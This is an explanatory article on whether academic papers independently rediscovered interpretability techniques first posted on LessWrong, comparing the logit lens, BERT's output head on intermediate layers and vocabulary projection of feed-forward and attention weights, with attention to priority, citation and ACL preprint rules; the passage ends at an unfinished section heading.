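# Independent academic rediscovery of interpretability results first posted on forums

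## Two places where interpretability results appear, and what counts as rediscovery

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Several basic techniques for interpreting language models, which are programs that continue a text one word or word-piece at a time, appeared between 2020 and 2022 in two places. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) published at academic conferences and workshops. Other people, many of them drawn to the subject by concern about the safety of advanced AI, wrote on blogs and on the web forum LessWrong. Some techniques appeared in both places, and the later version often doesn't cite the earlier one.

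This overlap may mean that academics independently rediscovered results already posted on a forum. For that to be true of a given result, the forum post must have come first, the technical content must match, and the academics must not have known about the post. Even for the best-known example, the "logit lens" (a way of decoding a model's intermediate layers into words), it is not obvious that the forum came first.

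### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. One example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 items. Its largest version represents each token as a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 predicts the next token in five steps.

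1. Embedding. The model looks up the token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of 1,600 numbers for each vocabulary item, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Call the result h(0).
2. Layers. Each of 48 layers reads the current vector and adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as h(k) = h(k−1) + a(k) + f(k). Here a(k) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f(k) comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on one token's vector at a time.
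3. Final normalization. The model shifts and rescales the last vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard spread, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts.
4. Unembedding. It multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items. In GPT-2 this matrix is the embedding matrix turned on its side (its transpose).
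5. Softmax. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities that sum to one.

The vector h(k) that the model holds for one token after layer k is a hidden state. The running sum of which the hidden states are successive snapshots is the residual stream. Inside a feed-forward layer there are two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, produces one number for each "neuron", which measures how strongly that neuron fires. The second matrix holds one vector per neuron, the neuron's value vector, and the layer adds each value vector to the residual stream in proportion to the firing. (Attention has "values" of its own, which are something else.)

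All these vectors have the same length, so a researcher can take one from the middle of the network and multiply it by the unembedding matrix to see which words score highest. This method, called vocabulary projection, can be applied to activations, which depend on the text the model is reading, or to weights, which stay fixed after training. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting words mean anything.

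### The forum post and the academic paper

Creating a LessWrong account requires a username, an email address and a password, according to the site's FAQ, so writers can easily stay pseudonymous. Moderators review new users' submissions and sort all new posts. Readers then vote, and votes from users with high reputation scores count for more. The same team launched the narrower AI Alignment Forum in 2018. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum had 50 to 100 members who could post without review and could promote other people's LessWrong posts. Non-members' submissions could wait up to three days for a decision but appeared on LessWrong in the meantime. The founders thought immediate publication, with readers rating quality afterwards, would serve a young field better than journals.

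Commenters on *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described the logit lens, did much of what a referee does, but in public and after publication. One objected that the post's measure of difference between two probability distributions does not behave like a distance, so the picture of the model abruptly discarding its input was misleading. Nostalgebraist agreed, added a section with new plots and credited two commenters. Another reader doubted that GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix at the end, and got an answer with line numbers from OpenAI's code. A later commenter added a missing reference to a paper on BERT, an earlier Google language model, and judged that the paper contained "essentially the same technique" some months before the post.

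The academic route had more stages. Authors could put a preprint on arXiv, a server whose moderators screen papers but do not referee them. They sent the paper to a conference, where anonymous reviewers assessed it, and the published version included a list of references. For submission deadlines from 2018 until January 12, 2024, the main NLP venues followed an Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) policy of rejecting papers whose authors posted a preprint under their own names between one month before the deadline and the decision. Authors could post earlier, though ACL encouraged them to wait.

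Most of them did not post early. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, matched 46,923 papers from ACL venues against arXiv. In 2019, the share with a preprint online before the submission deadline was under 8%, both at the 50 institutions that published most and at those outside the top 250. Overall, the share was 19.9% in 2023, the last full year of the rule, and 47.8% in 2025. A typical ACL paper from 2020 to 2022 therefore became public at least a full review period after the manuscript was finished, whereas a forum post could go up the day its author finished it. If a forum post appeared two or three months before a paper, that is weak evidence about who had the idea first.

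The two routes also had different readers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on forums, blogs and chat servers or at invite-only workshops, and that many NLP researchers were unaware of this community's growth. Regardless of a paper's method, they assign it to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through AI alignment or mechanistic interpretability, and to the NLP interpretability community if its lead authors have close ties to ACL's interpretability venues. This rule is workable, but it classifies researchers by their networks and doesn't show what any of them had read.

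### Priority, sameness and ignorance

Sociologists call it a multiple discovery when two or more parties separately find the same thing. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, includes both near-simultaneous finds and cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery somebody else made years before. The repeat is a rediscovery. Merton's explanation is that the first announcement gets lost in the mass of scientific information, so somebody has to make it again. An academic paper counts as an independent rediscovery of a forum-first result (one whose earliest known public statement is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum) only if three conditions hold.

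The forum version must have priority, meaning that it was public first. This is usually easy to check for arXiv papers, because every submission receives a date stamp and every version stays public. arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* recommends this record as an aid to verifying priority. A result first added in a paper's second version takes that version's date. Forum posts are harder to date in detail, since authors edit them in place. *interpreting GPT* carries one edit marked May 17, 2021 and another with no date. Only the dated documents can settle priority, and later surveys are poor evidence of it. Rai and colleagues call the logit lens the first technique to project a model's intermediate activations into its vocabulary with the unembedding matrix, which seems to conflict with the BERT paper that the commenter under the original post found.

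The two works must also contain the same result, though the results can match more or less closely. They may share an operation, such as multiplying hidden states by the unembedding matrix, or a finding, such as that the model's best guess improves gradually from layer to layer. Or they may share only an idea, such as that the middle of the network already holds a preliminary answer. One researcher might test that idea with vocabulary projection and another by training a separate classifier on each layer.

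Some differences are too small to count as separate techniques. For example, nostalgebraist's plots leave out the learned multiplication and shift at the end of the normalization step, while the formula in Rai and colleagues' review includes them. Decoding value vectors instead of hidden states is a larger change, because a decoded hidden state describes how the model handles one passage of text, while a decoded value vector describes something the model does with any text that makes the corresponding neuron fire.

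Large statistical studies need a coarser standard. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) looks for "functional equivalence", where independent papers build on the same idea to address similar problems. It argues that citation links alone cannot identify multiple discoveries. This standard is sensible for searching a huge citation network, but it is too loose for a handful of cases that can be read in full, because a shared idea would be enough to pass.

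Finally, the later authors must not have known of the earlier result. This is the hardest condition to establish because it depends on what someone knew at the time. Direct testimony is the best evidence, and there is some on the forum side too. nostalgebraist opens the post by saying that, to the writer's knowledge, the observation had not appeared elsewhere. But Merton documents at length how much scientists care about priority, including those whose biographers insist that they did not, so witnesses have a motive to claim independence. They can also be sincerely mistaken. Merton quotes Freud, who found on reflection that several ideas he had thought were his own came from sources he had long forgotten.

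### Overlap that is not rediscovery

Two works can share a result and still fail one of these conditions. If neither was public while the other was in progress, the overlap is simultaneous discovery. ACL set a practical cutoff by treating papers that appeared less than three months before a submission deadline as contemporaneous, and it did not expect authors to compare their work with them in detail.

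Simultaneous discoverers may well cite each other, so a citation does not rule out independence. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a hand check of 80 highly cited papers that an algorithm had flagged as possible simultaneous discoveries. In 34 of them, the authors had made the discovery independently and explicitly referred to their counterparts. Another 30 were cases of the same authors spreading one finding over several publications. The check doesn't show how often independent discoverers fail to cite each other, because it counts only independent cases with an acknowledgment.

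Knowing extension, in which later authors have read the earlier work and build on it, is not rediscovery. For example, dozens of later posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, including *Progress Report 4: logit lens redux* from April 2022. An academic paper that took the technique from the post and said so would also be a knowing extension.

Rediscovery is awkward to judge when a researcher may have picked up a method from a colleague, a talk or somebody's code without ever seeing where it began. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, give an idea of how common indirect credit is in formal literature. They searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that unmistakably name a discovery, and counted how often a paper used such a phrase without citing the work that introduced the discovery. For the founding papers in their sample,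 these hidden citations were about as frequent as explicit ones (0.98 to 1). In most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited some other work that did cite the original. The people who wrote these papers knew the result, whether or not they had read its source.

### Why a missing citation is not enough

A missing citation in an NLP paper is weak evidence that its authors did not know of the earlier work, partly because of ACL's rules. ACL asked authors to cite all relevant prior work, however it was presented, and required them to credit anything that had influenced them, but it also allowed that they might be excused for not knowing all unpublished work. It told reviewers to point out an uncited preprint but in general not to penalize authors for missing it. A forum post with no refereed version was at least as easy to leave out. An author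 who had never heard of the post and one who had seen it and thought it not worth citing could therefore submit identical reference lists, and neither was likely to be penalized.

The habit of neglecting older work is another possible cause, but it does not explain these omissions well, because the forum posts were months or at most a couple of years old when the academic papers appeared. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of 71,500 NLP papers from 1990 to 2021, discusses this habit as "citational amnesia", the tendency to cite too little of the good work that is more than a few years old.

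Hidden citation fits somewhat better, and it leaves a trace to look for in a paper's wording. A paper that used the phrase "logit lens" with no reference would show that its authors had encountered the technique, directly or at second hand. A paper that describes the same operation in different terms and cites nothing for it is consistent with either independent rediscovery or deliberate omission.

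Changes between versions of a paper can help to separate these. ACL wanted reviewers to raise uncited work so that authors could discuss it in the final text. If a published paper cites a forum post that its first preprint did not, the most likely explanation is that someone told the authors about the post in between, though they may have known all along and added the citation only when asked. A paper that cites the post from its first version may still report work that its authors finished before they found the post. Without testimony or an informative revision, the authors' ignorance of the post is unproven.

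## Reading predictions from intermediate layers: three versions from 2020

Three works from 2020 applied a language model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into words, to hidden states from earlier layers. Kao and colleagues posted the earliest, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, on arXiv in January. In August, nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, and someone later mentioned the BERT paper in a comment there. In December, Geva, Schuster and colleagues ran a similar analysis as one part of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

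At the time, researchers often studied hidden states by training a separate classifier on each layer, for example to recognize parts of speech. Such a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. These three works instead reused each model's existing readout, so if the decoded words made sense, extra training could not be the reason.

### BERT's output head on every layer

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, and it is trained to predict selected tokens using the words on both sides. As Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) describe in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, training selects 15% of the tokens at random as targets. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases.

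BERT's output head also has more parts than GPT-2's, as *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) shows by setting the two side by side. For a last hidden state x, BERT computes

x′ = GELU(x · W_FC + b_FC)

p = softmax(LayerNorm(x′) · W_emb + b_last)

Here W_FC is a square matrix of learned weights, GELU is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, W_emb holds the word embeddings, and the b terms are learned constants. GPT-2 has no equivalent of the first line.

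Kao and colleagues fed this head the hidden states from every layer instead of only the last. At each position they checked whether the highest-scoring word matched the input token. Their sentences came from SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences, and contained no masks. With most of the models they tried, but not BERT-large, the head recovered over 80% of the input tokens from intermediate layers, although it had been trained only on vectors from the last layer.

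Because nothing was masked, BERT's correct output at each position was the input token itself, so a layer could score well by keeping the input embedding mostly intact. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that the last layer's readout fits the earlier layers, but we can't use it to determine when BERT's prediction forms, since the answer is already in the input.

Kao and colleagues then used the observation to make models deeper. They inserted copies of some layers into a pretrained model before fine-tuning it (training it further on a specific task). The head could still reconstruct the input from models with duplicated layers. Several of the deeper models beat their baselines on SQuAD, a question-answering test, and on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores hardly improved on SST-2, where the baselines were already high. Copying one layer several times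 made performance worse, and no extended version of BERT-large beat the original.

### The logit lens

nostalgebraist worked with the 48-layer version of GPT-2. With a and f again standing for each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, the model's final logits, written out from any layer k, are

logits = LayerNorm(h(k) + a(k+1) + f(k+1) + … + a(48) + f(48)) · W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as what remains when every term after h(k) is zero:

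LogitLens(h(k)) = LayerNorm(h(k)) · W_U

The result is the prediction GPT-2 would make if all the later layers added nothing.

The main example in the post is 20 tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots show the top-scoring word at each position for every second layer. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense such as "Garland" and sometimes words of roughly the right kind, and later guesses were better. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". The guesses converged on GPT-2's final answer even when it was wrong. After "model with 175", they moved from "million" to a comma, while the real text continued with "billion".

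nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gave to GPT-2's eventual top word. In most cases that word was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even where another word was still ahead of it.

These plots show chosen passages, with no average over a larger sample. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) later reported averages for the same readout on the same size of GPT-2, using 3,000 Wikipedia sentences. It compared the readout with a linear map fitted separately for each layer. Up to layer 44, the fitted map's top guess agreed with the full model's more often than the plain readout's did, by over 20 percentage points. The middle layers therefore contain a good deal of information about the final answer that the logit lens misses.

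The post's more surprising observation was that the input seemed to vanish after the first layer, and everything from there on looked like a guess about the next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding a token's raw embedding gives back almost exactly that token. nostalgebraist had expected the layers to change gradually from looking like the input to looking like the output.

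Part of this impression came from the measure that a commenter criticized, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

with the sum running over all words w. The post took GPT-2's final distribution as p and each layer's distribution as q. This quantity becomes enormous when q gives almost no probability to words that p considers likely, which is what happens when q puts nearly everything on the input token. After the first layer it drops steeply. But KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, so a steep drop in divergence from the output does not establish that the model has moved equally far from the input.

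In response, nostalgebraist added plots that take the input distribution as p. Since that distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token t, the divergence is close to −log q(t), which measures how improbable the input token is at that layer. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

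Some tokens survived much better than others. One test text used the word "plasma" twice, in a pattern that let the model predict the second occurrence easily by copying the first. GPT-2 did predict it, but under the lens "plasma" ranked low at that position until the last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually prominent through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but acknowledged that "G" and "PT", at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract, were not preserved nearly as well. Even in the post's own examples, the claim that the input disappears holds for the top guess but only loosely for the rest of the distribution.

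### The layer-by-layer analysis in a paper on feed-forward layers

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. Like GPT-2, it predicts the next token from the preceding ones. The earlier parts of their paper examine which text makes individual neurons in the feed-forward layers fire and which words each neuron's value vector favors. In section 5.2, they study how the whole model's prediction changes from layer to layer, using 4,000 random prefixes (beginnings of sentences) from the model's validation set.

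They write r(k) for the residual stream just before the feed-forward part of layer k, which already includes that layer's attention output. In the notation used above, r(k) = h(k−1) + a(k). The feed-forward part reads a normalized copy of r(k) and adds its own output f(k), which gives h(k). To see what r(k) predicts, they compute

p = softmax(r(k) · E)

where E is their name for the unembedding matrix. This formula is a simplification. Their model has a vocabulary of around 270,000 tokens, and where they introduce the projection they note that in practice they used an adaptive softmax, a readout that handles common and rare words separately.

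For roughly a third of the prefixes, the top word in the bottom few layers was already the model's final choice. That share grew quickly from layer 10 onward, as did the probability of the final word. The count compares each layer only with the final output, so a word that matches at layer 3 may not have stayed on top in between. Still, the count is an average over a random sample, and the forum post has no such average.

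Geva and colleagues also examined how the feed-forward part affects the prediction. They decoded r(k), f(k) and their sum, and compared the three top words. In the great majority of cases, the sum had the same top word as r(k), usually even though f(k) had a different one. When the sum's top word differed from that of r(k), it was rarely the top word of f(k) and usually a third word.

For example, suppose r(k) gives words A, B and C the scores 5, 4.8 and 1, and f(k) gives them −2, 0 and 1. A leads in r(k) and C leads in f(k), but the sums are 3, 4.8 and 2, so B wins. Geva and colleagues conjecture that feed-forward layers often act as a veto on the current top word in this way. They checked 100 such changes in the last layer by hand. In 66 the new word was distant in meaning from the old one ("people" to "same", for instance), and in 34 it was related ("later" to "earlier").

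### Why an untrained readout can work

A readout for the last layer is not guaranteed to make sense of an earlier one. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but whose layers each rotate the vector first. The lens would show gibberish even though all the information would still be there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states more generally that the residual stream has no built-in basis (no fixed assignment of meanings to directions) and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

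The residual connection is the usual explanation for why the lens works anyway. A layer computes x + f(x), and training only shapes f. If f is zero, the vector passes through unchanged. To rotate the vector, f would have to learn the difference between the rotated vector and the original, and the training objective doesn't reward this. So a direction that represents a word at the end of the network is likely to mean something similar a few layers earlier.

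nostalgebraist added a second reason, weight decay, which is a penalty on the squares of a model's weights. Assume for simplicity that the size of a layer's update is proportional to the size of its weights. Making a change of size 1 in a single layer then costs 1² = 1, while spreading it evenly over 48 layers costs 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48. Training with such a penalty favors many small steps over one large one, and this would explain why the guesses change smoothly.

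Neither reason explains why the intermediate guesses should get better. Belrose and colleagues take up an argument from earlier work on image classifiers that does. If the updates are small, the final loss is approximately

loss(h(k)) + Σ ⟨F(j), gradient of the loss at h(j)⟩

where loss(h(k)) is the loss from applying the final readout right after layer k, F(j) is the update that layer j adds, the angle brackets denote an inner product and the sum runs over the remaining layers. Training can push this total down by making each update point against the gradient. An update like that lowers the loss one would get by reading out immediately. In Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, Belrose and colleagues found that the updates at every layer pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was slight, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far greater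 than for random vectors of that length.

They also replaced each of the 32 layers in turn with one that does nothing. Only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. This fits the jump that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer. A commenter under the post had attributed the jump to the first layer bringing in the preceding text, since before that layer a vector reflects only a single token.

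Kao and colleagues doubted that residual connections fully explained BERT's results, with good reason. BERT-large has the same residual connections as BERT-base, but its layers behaved quite differently under the same test. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the largest version of ALBERT, a BERT variant that shares one set of weights across its layers, behaved much more like BERT-base.

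BERT's order of operations weakens the explanation further. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the vector that each part of a layer reads and leaves the residual stream itself unchanged, while BERT normalizes the stream itself after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network with BERT's arrangement, explains that these repeated normalizations transform the stream at each layer, so a single normalization before the readout is no longer enough. This makes it even more striking that BERT's head worked on most layers of most of the models.

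Independent evidence suggests that the layers of BERT-base are unusually compatible with one another. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) reports the results of all 66 possible swaps of two layers in a BERT-base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on a language-inference task. The model lost surprisingly little accuracy, and three more rounds of fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

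Even among models built like GPT-2, some have layers that share a basis much less than others do. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with two other next-token predictors, BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. They also found that hidden states become less statistically similar the further apart their layers are. The post happened to use GPT-2, on which the method works fairly well.

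### How close the three versions are

The table sets out the main technical differences.

| | Kao and colleagues | *interpreting GPT* | Geva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT and relatives, including ALBERT | GPT-2, 48 layers | 16-layer next-token model |
| Vector | output of each layer | output of each layer | residual stream before each feed-forward part |
| Readout | learned layer with GELU, normalization, word embeddings | normalization, unembedding matrix | unembedding matrix |
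| Text | SST-2 sentences | a few chosen passages | 4,000 random prefixes |
| Compared with | input token | final output, then also input | final output |

The post and the paper by Geva and colleagues use nearly the same operation. Reading the stream half a layer earlier or later makes little difference to the method, but normalization matters somewhat more. Leaving aside the learned rescaling, normalization subtracts the mean m of the entries of the vector r and divides by their spread s. This changes the score of a word with embedding e from r · e to (r · e − m · Σe) / s, where Σe is the sum of the embedding's entries. Dividing by s doesn't change the ranking of words, but subtracting m · Σe can, though only to the extent that Σe differs from word to word. The division does change the probabilities, because dividing all the logits by a larger number makes the distribution flatter. The two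 works' results about top words are therefore more or less comparable, but their probability curves are not directly comparable.

Later descriptions of the logit lens differ on whether to include the normalization. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes it in its formula, as Belrose and colleagues do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits the lens to nostalgebraist but writes it as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state, without normalization, as Geva and colleagues wrote their own method.

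Kao and colleagues' operation also counts as the logit lens if the term means applying a model's own final readout to an earlier hidden state, so in that sense the commenter who called it essentially the same technique was right. But with a purely linear readout, the scores for a sum of vectors are the sums of their separate scores, as in the example with words A, B and C, so a researcher can decode what a single component adds. This doesn't hold for BERT's head, because it includes a nonlinear step, GELU. BERT's extra layer may also translate between the basis of its hidden states and that of its word embeddings. If so, the result shows that BERT's layers are compatible with its last layer, but is weaker evidence about whether they are compatible with the embeddings.

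The findings differ more than the operations do. Predictions read from BERT's intermediate layers matched the input, while those from GPT-2 and from Geva and colleagues' model moved toward the next token. Much of this difference follows from what the models are trained to do. Voita and colleagues trained transformers of one design on the same data with different objectives, and estimated how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input token. In next-token models, this information declined from layer to layer. In gap-filling models like BERT, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers when the input token was also the correct answer, as it is in Kao and colleagues' test. At positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the input fell and information about the correct answer rose in both kinds of model.

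A test of BERT closer to the forum post would therefore mask a word and track the model's prediction for it across layers. Yom Din and colleagues did this with a 24-layer BERT. In the first ten layers, the top word from the untrained readout was almost never among the final model's ten highest-ranked words. For a sentence about shoulder surgery with the date masked, the head's top predictions at layer 12 were "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", whereas the last layer gave names of months. These findings suggest that Kao and colleagues' result does not carry over to predictions, but the 24-layer model is BERT-large, which was already the exception in their test. Yom Din and colleagues saw broadly the same trends in the 12-layer version, though the scores of the two sizes did not match.

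The training objective doesn't fully explain the difference either. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Both models predict the next token, as GPT-2 does, but their lens results look rather like BERT's in Kao and colleagues' test. If nostalgebraist had started with one of them, the post might have reported much the same result as the January paper.

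Kao and colleagues read predictions from intermediate layers before the post was published. The post was the first of the three to report that a next-token model's guess forms gradually and is often settled well before the final layer. Section 5.2 of Geva and colleagues' paper repeats this finding closely enough to be a candidate for rediscovery. Kao and colleagues did not make this finding, and could not have done so with the unmasked sentences they used.

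Each work also had something the others lacked. Kao and colleagues tested a whole family of models, which is how they found the exception, and they tried a practical use. The post followed single tokens through the network and compared the layers with the input as well as the output, so it could show a case like "plasma" that an average would hide. It also included a notebook where readers could run the lens on their own text. Geva and colleagues measured how often a prediction is already in place, and separated the feed-forward part's contribution from what was there before it. None of the three altered a decoded direction inside a model to see whether the final prediction changed accordingly, so they leave open whether the later layers use the guesses that the readout finds.

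## Reading weights as lists of words: the academic and forum versions

Vocabulary projection works on a model's weights as well as on its hidden states, so researchers can get a list of words for a neuron or an attention head without running the model. The best-known forum post on this, by Beren Millidge and Sid Black, appeared on LessWrong in November 2022. Geva and colleagues had already decoded weights in their December 2020 paper, so the academic version of the basic idea came almost two years earlier.

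### From hidden states to weights

Only one line of algebra separates decoding hidden states from decoding weights. Let E be the unembedding matrix with one row per vocabulary item, so that Ex is the list of logits for a vector x. Suppose the residual stream holds x, and a neuron with value vector v fires with strength m. The neuron adds m·v to the stream. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

E(x + m·v) = Ex + m·Ev

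The term Ex is the logit lens readout before the neuron acts, and m·Ev is what the neuron adds to each word's score. The vector Ev depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once, sort it and read the top words.

In a small example model, vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has three words, with x = (2, 1), v = (−1, 2) and m = 1.5.

| Word | Row of E | Ex | Ev | E(x + 1.5v) |
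|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| run | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −4.5 |

"Tea" leads at first, but the neuron raises the probability of "dog", the top word in its value vector's list, from 27% to 97% after softmax. The result depends on m, which measures how strongly the neuron fires. "Tea" scores 2 − m and "dog" scores 1 + 2m, so "dog" leads only if m is greater than 1/3. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call m the dynamic coefficient and a word's entry in Ev its static score. The word list gives only the static scores, not how often or how strongly the neuron fires. In GPT-2, m can be slightly negative because GELU dips below zero for some inputs, and the neuron then lowers the scores of the words at the top of its list.

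The equation is exact for a readout taken immediately after the neuron acts. But later layers also receive x + m·v, and their response may matter more than the direct effect on the logits. The equation leaves out the final normalization, though Geva and colleagues report that their findings hold when they include it. The algebra also doesn't imply that the top words in Ev will have anything in common.

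The derivation is so short that anyone who knew the logit lens could have extended it to weights without help. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe doing roughly this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They credit nostalgebraist's logit lens with using the same linear structure. Because the residual stream is a sum of many components' outputs, they find it natural to multiply out the weights to see how each component connects to the logits. Their version of reading weights therefore knowingly extends a forum result.

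### What value vectors promote

In 2020, Geva and colleagues multiplied each of the 65,536 value vectors in their 16-layer model by the unembedding matrix. They acknowledged that this "naïvely" assumes all layers use the same embedding space. To test the resulting predictions, they found the training text that activated each neuron most strongly and checked whether the next word matched the top prediction from that neuron's value vector.

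In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose quickly, reaching 3.5%, nearly 9,000 times the 0.0004% expected for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. But that baseline is very weak because it ignores how common words are. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English text, so guessing "the" every time might match about as often as the value vectors did.

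Word frequency is less likely to explain some of their other results. They picked the 100 value vectors that gave the highest probability to their top word, and 97 of these were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word followed at least one of the 50 texts on which the neuron fired most strongly. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and "part" came next in 92% of its 50 texts (for example, "owing in large part"). Another, in layer 16, predicted "line" correctly 84% of the time, in phrases like "ship of the line". These are the best cases from a large set, but they are specific enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

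A single neuron's list still gives little information about what its layer does. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's combined output was not the top word of any of its neurons.

The 2022 paper replaced the prediction test with a looser test of whether the words in a list share a theme. Graduate students in NLP read the top 30 words for 280 randomly chosen value vectors, 160 from the same 16-layer model (which the paper calls WikiLM) and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. They looked for patterns shared by at least four words. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" near the top, and another had "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". For comparison, the students also read lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

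In WikiLM, 55.1% of the top words fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The gap is wider than it looks, because the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors. That 22.7% must therefore consist of names, which are a large part of the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real vectors' top words belonged to a semantic pattern, compared with 4% for the random vectors. However, 63% of the top words from GPT-2's real value vectors fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think their counts are too low, because the task was hard (each vector took 8.5 minutes on average) and many items were rare words or fragments.

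Unlike the 2020 result, this one held in all layers. A vector in a low layer may favor words about measurement without predicting any particular next word, a pattern that the theme test can detect but the earlier test could not.

The students also read lists for the combined outputs of whole feed-forward layers. With function words and punctuation left out, only 19.7% of the top words in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, no better than for the random vectors. Getting readable lists therefore required splitting the output into neurons, even though the output's scores are, by linearity, the weighted sum of the neurons' scores.

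The same paper revised the conjecture from 2020 that feed-forward layers often veto the leading word. Geva and colleagues measured how the ten strongest neurons in a layer changed the leading word's score when it lost its place. On average, these neurons hardly lowered the score. The word usually fell because the layer raised the scores of other words.

They then used the word lists to change the model. Increasing the weight of just ten value vectors in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its generated text by almost 50%. This is better evidence than the annotations that a list can reflect what a vector does, because a coincidental resemblance between words would not have produced the effect. However, these vectors were chosen for the purpose, and a typical vector might be much less useful.

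### Attention heads as tables of word pairs

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, published their paper on their own website rather than on the forum or at an NLP conference. They studied small transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. Each head determines which earlier tokens to take information from and, separately, how that information affects the output.

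If t is the embedding of an earlier token, the head adds W_OV·t to the stream, scaled by the attention weight on that token. W_OV is a fixed matrix, the product of two of the head's weight matrices. The effect on the logits is E·W_OV·t, scaled by the same attention weight. This is the equation for neurons again, with W_OV·t in place of the value vector and the attention weight in place of m. Computing E·W_OV·t for every token gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. A second table, computed from a matrix called W_QK, shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one.

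With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and read them as "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely. Most heads seemed to use much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of the token they attend to. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

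The tables also explained an odd type of error. The first table links "keep" to possible next words and the second links it to current words, but neither involves all three together. A head that favors both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The reason would be hard to guess from the model's output alone.

Elhage and colleagues said they had much less success with feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva and colleagues had been decoding those layers since 2020. The two groups applied the same operation to different parts of the network and got different findings.

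### Projecting every weight

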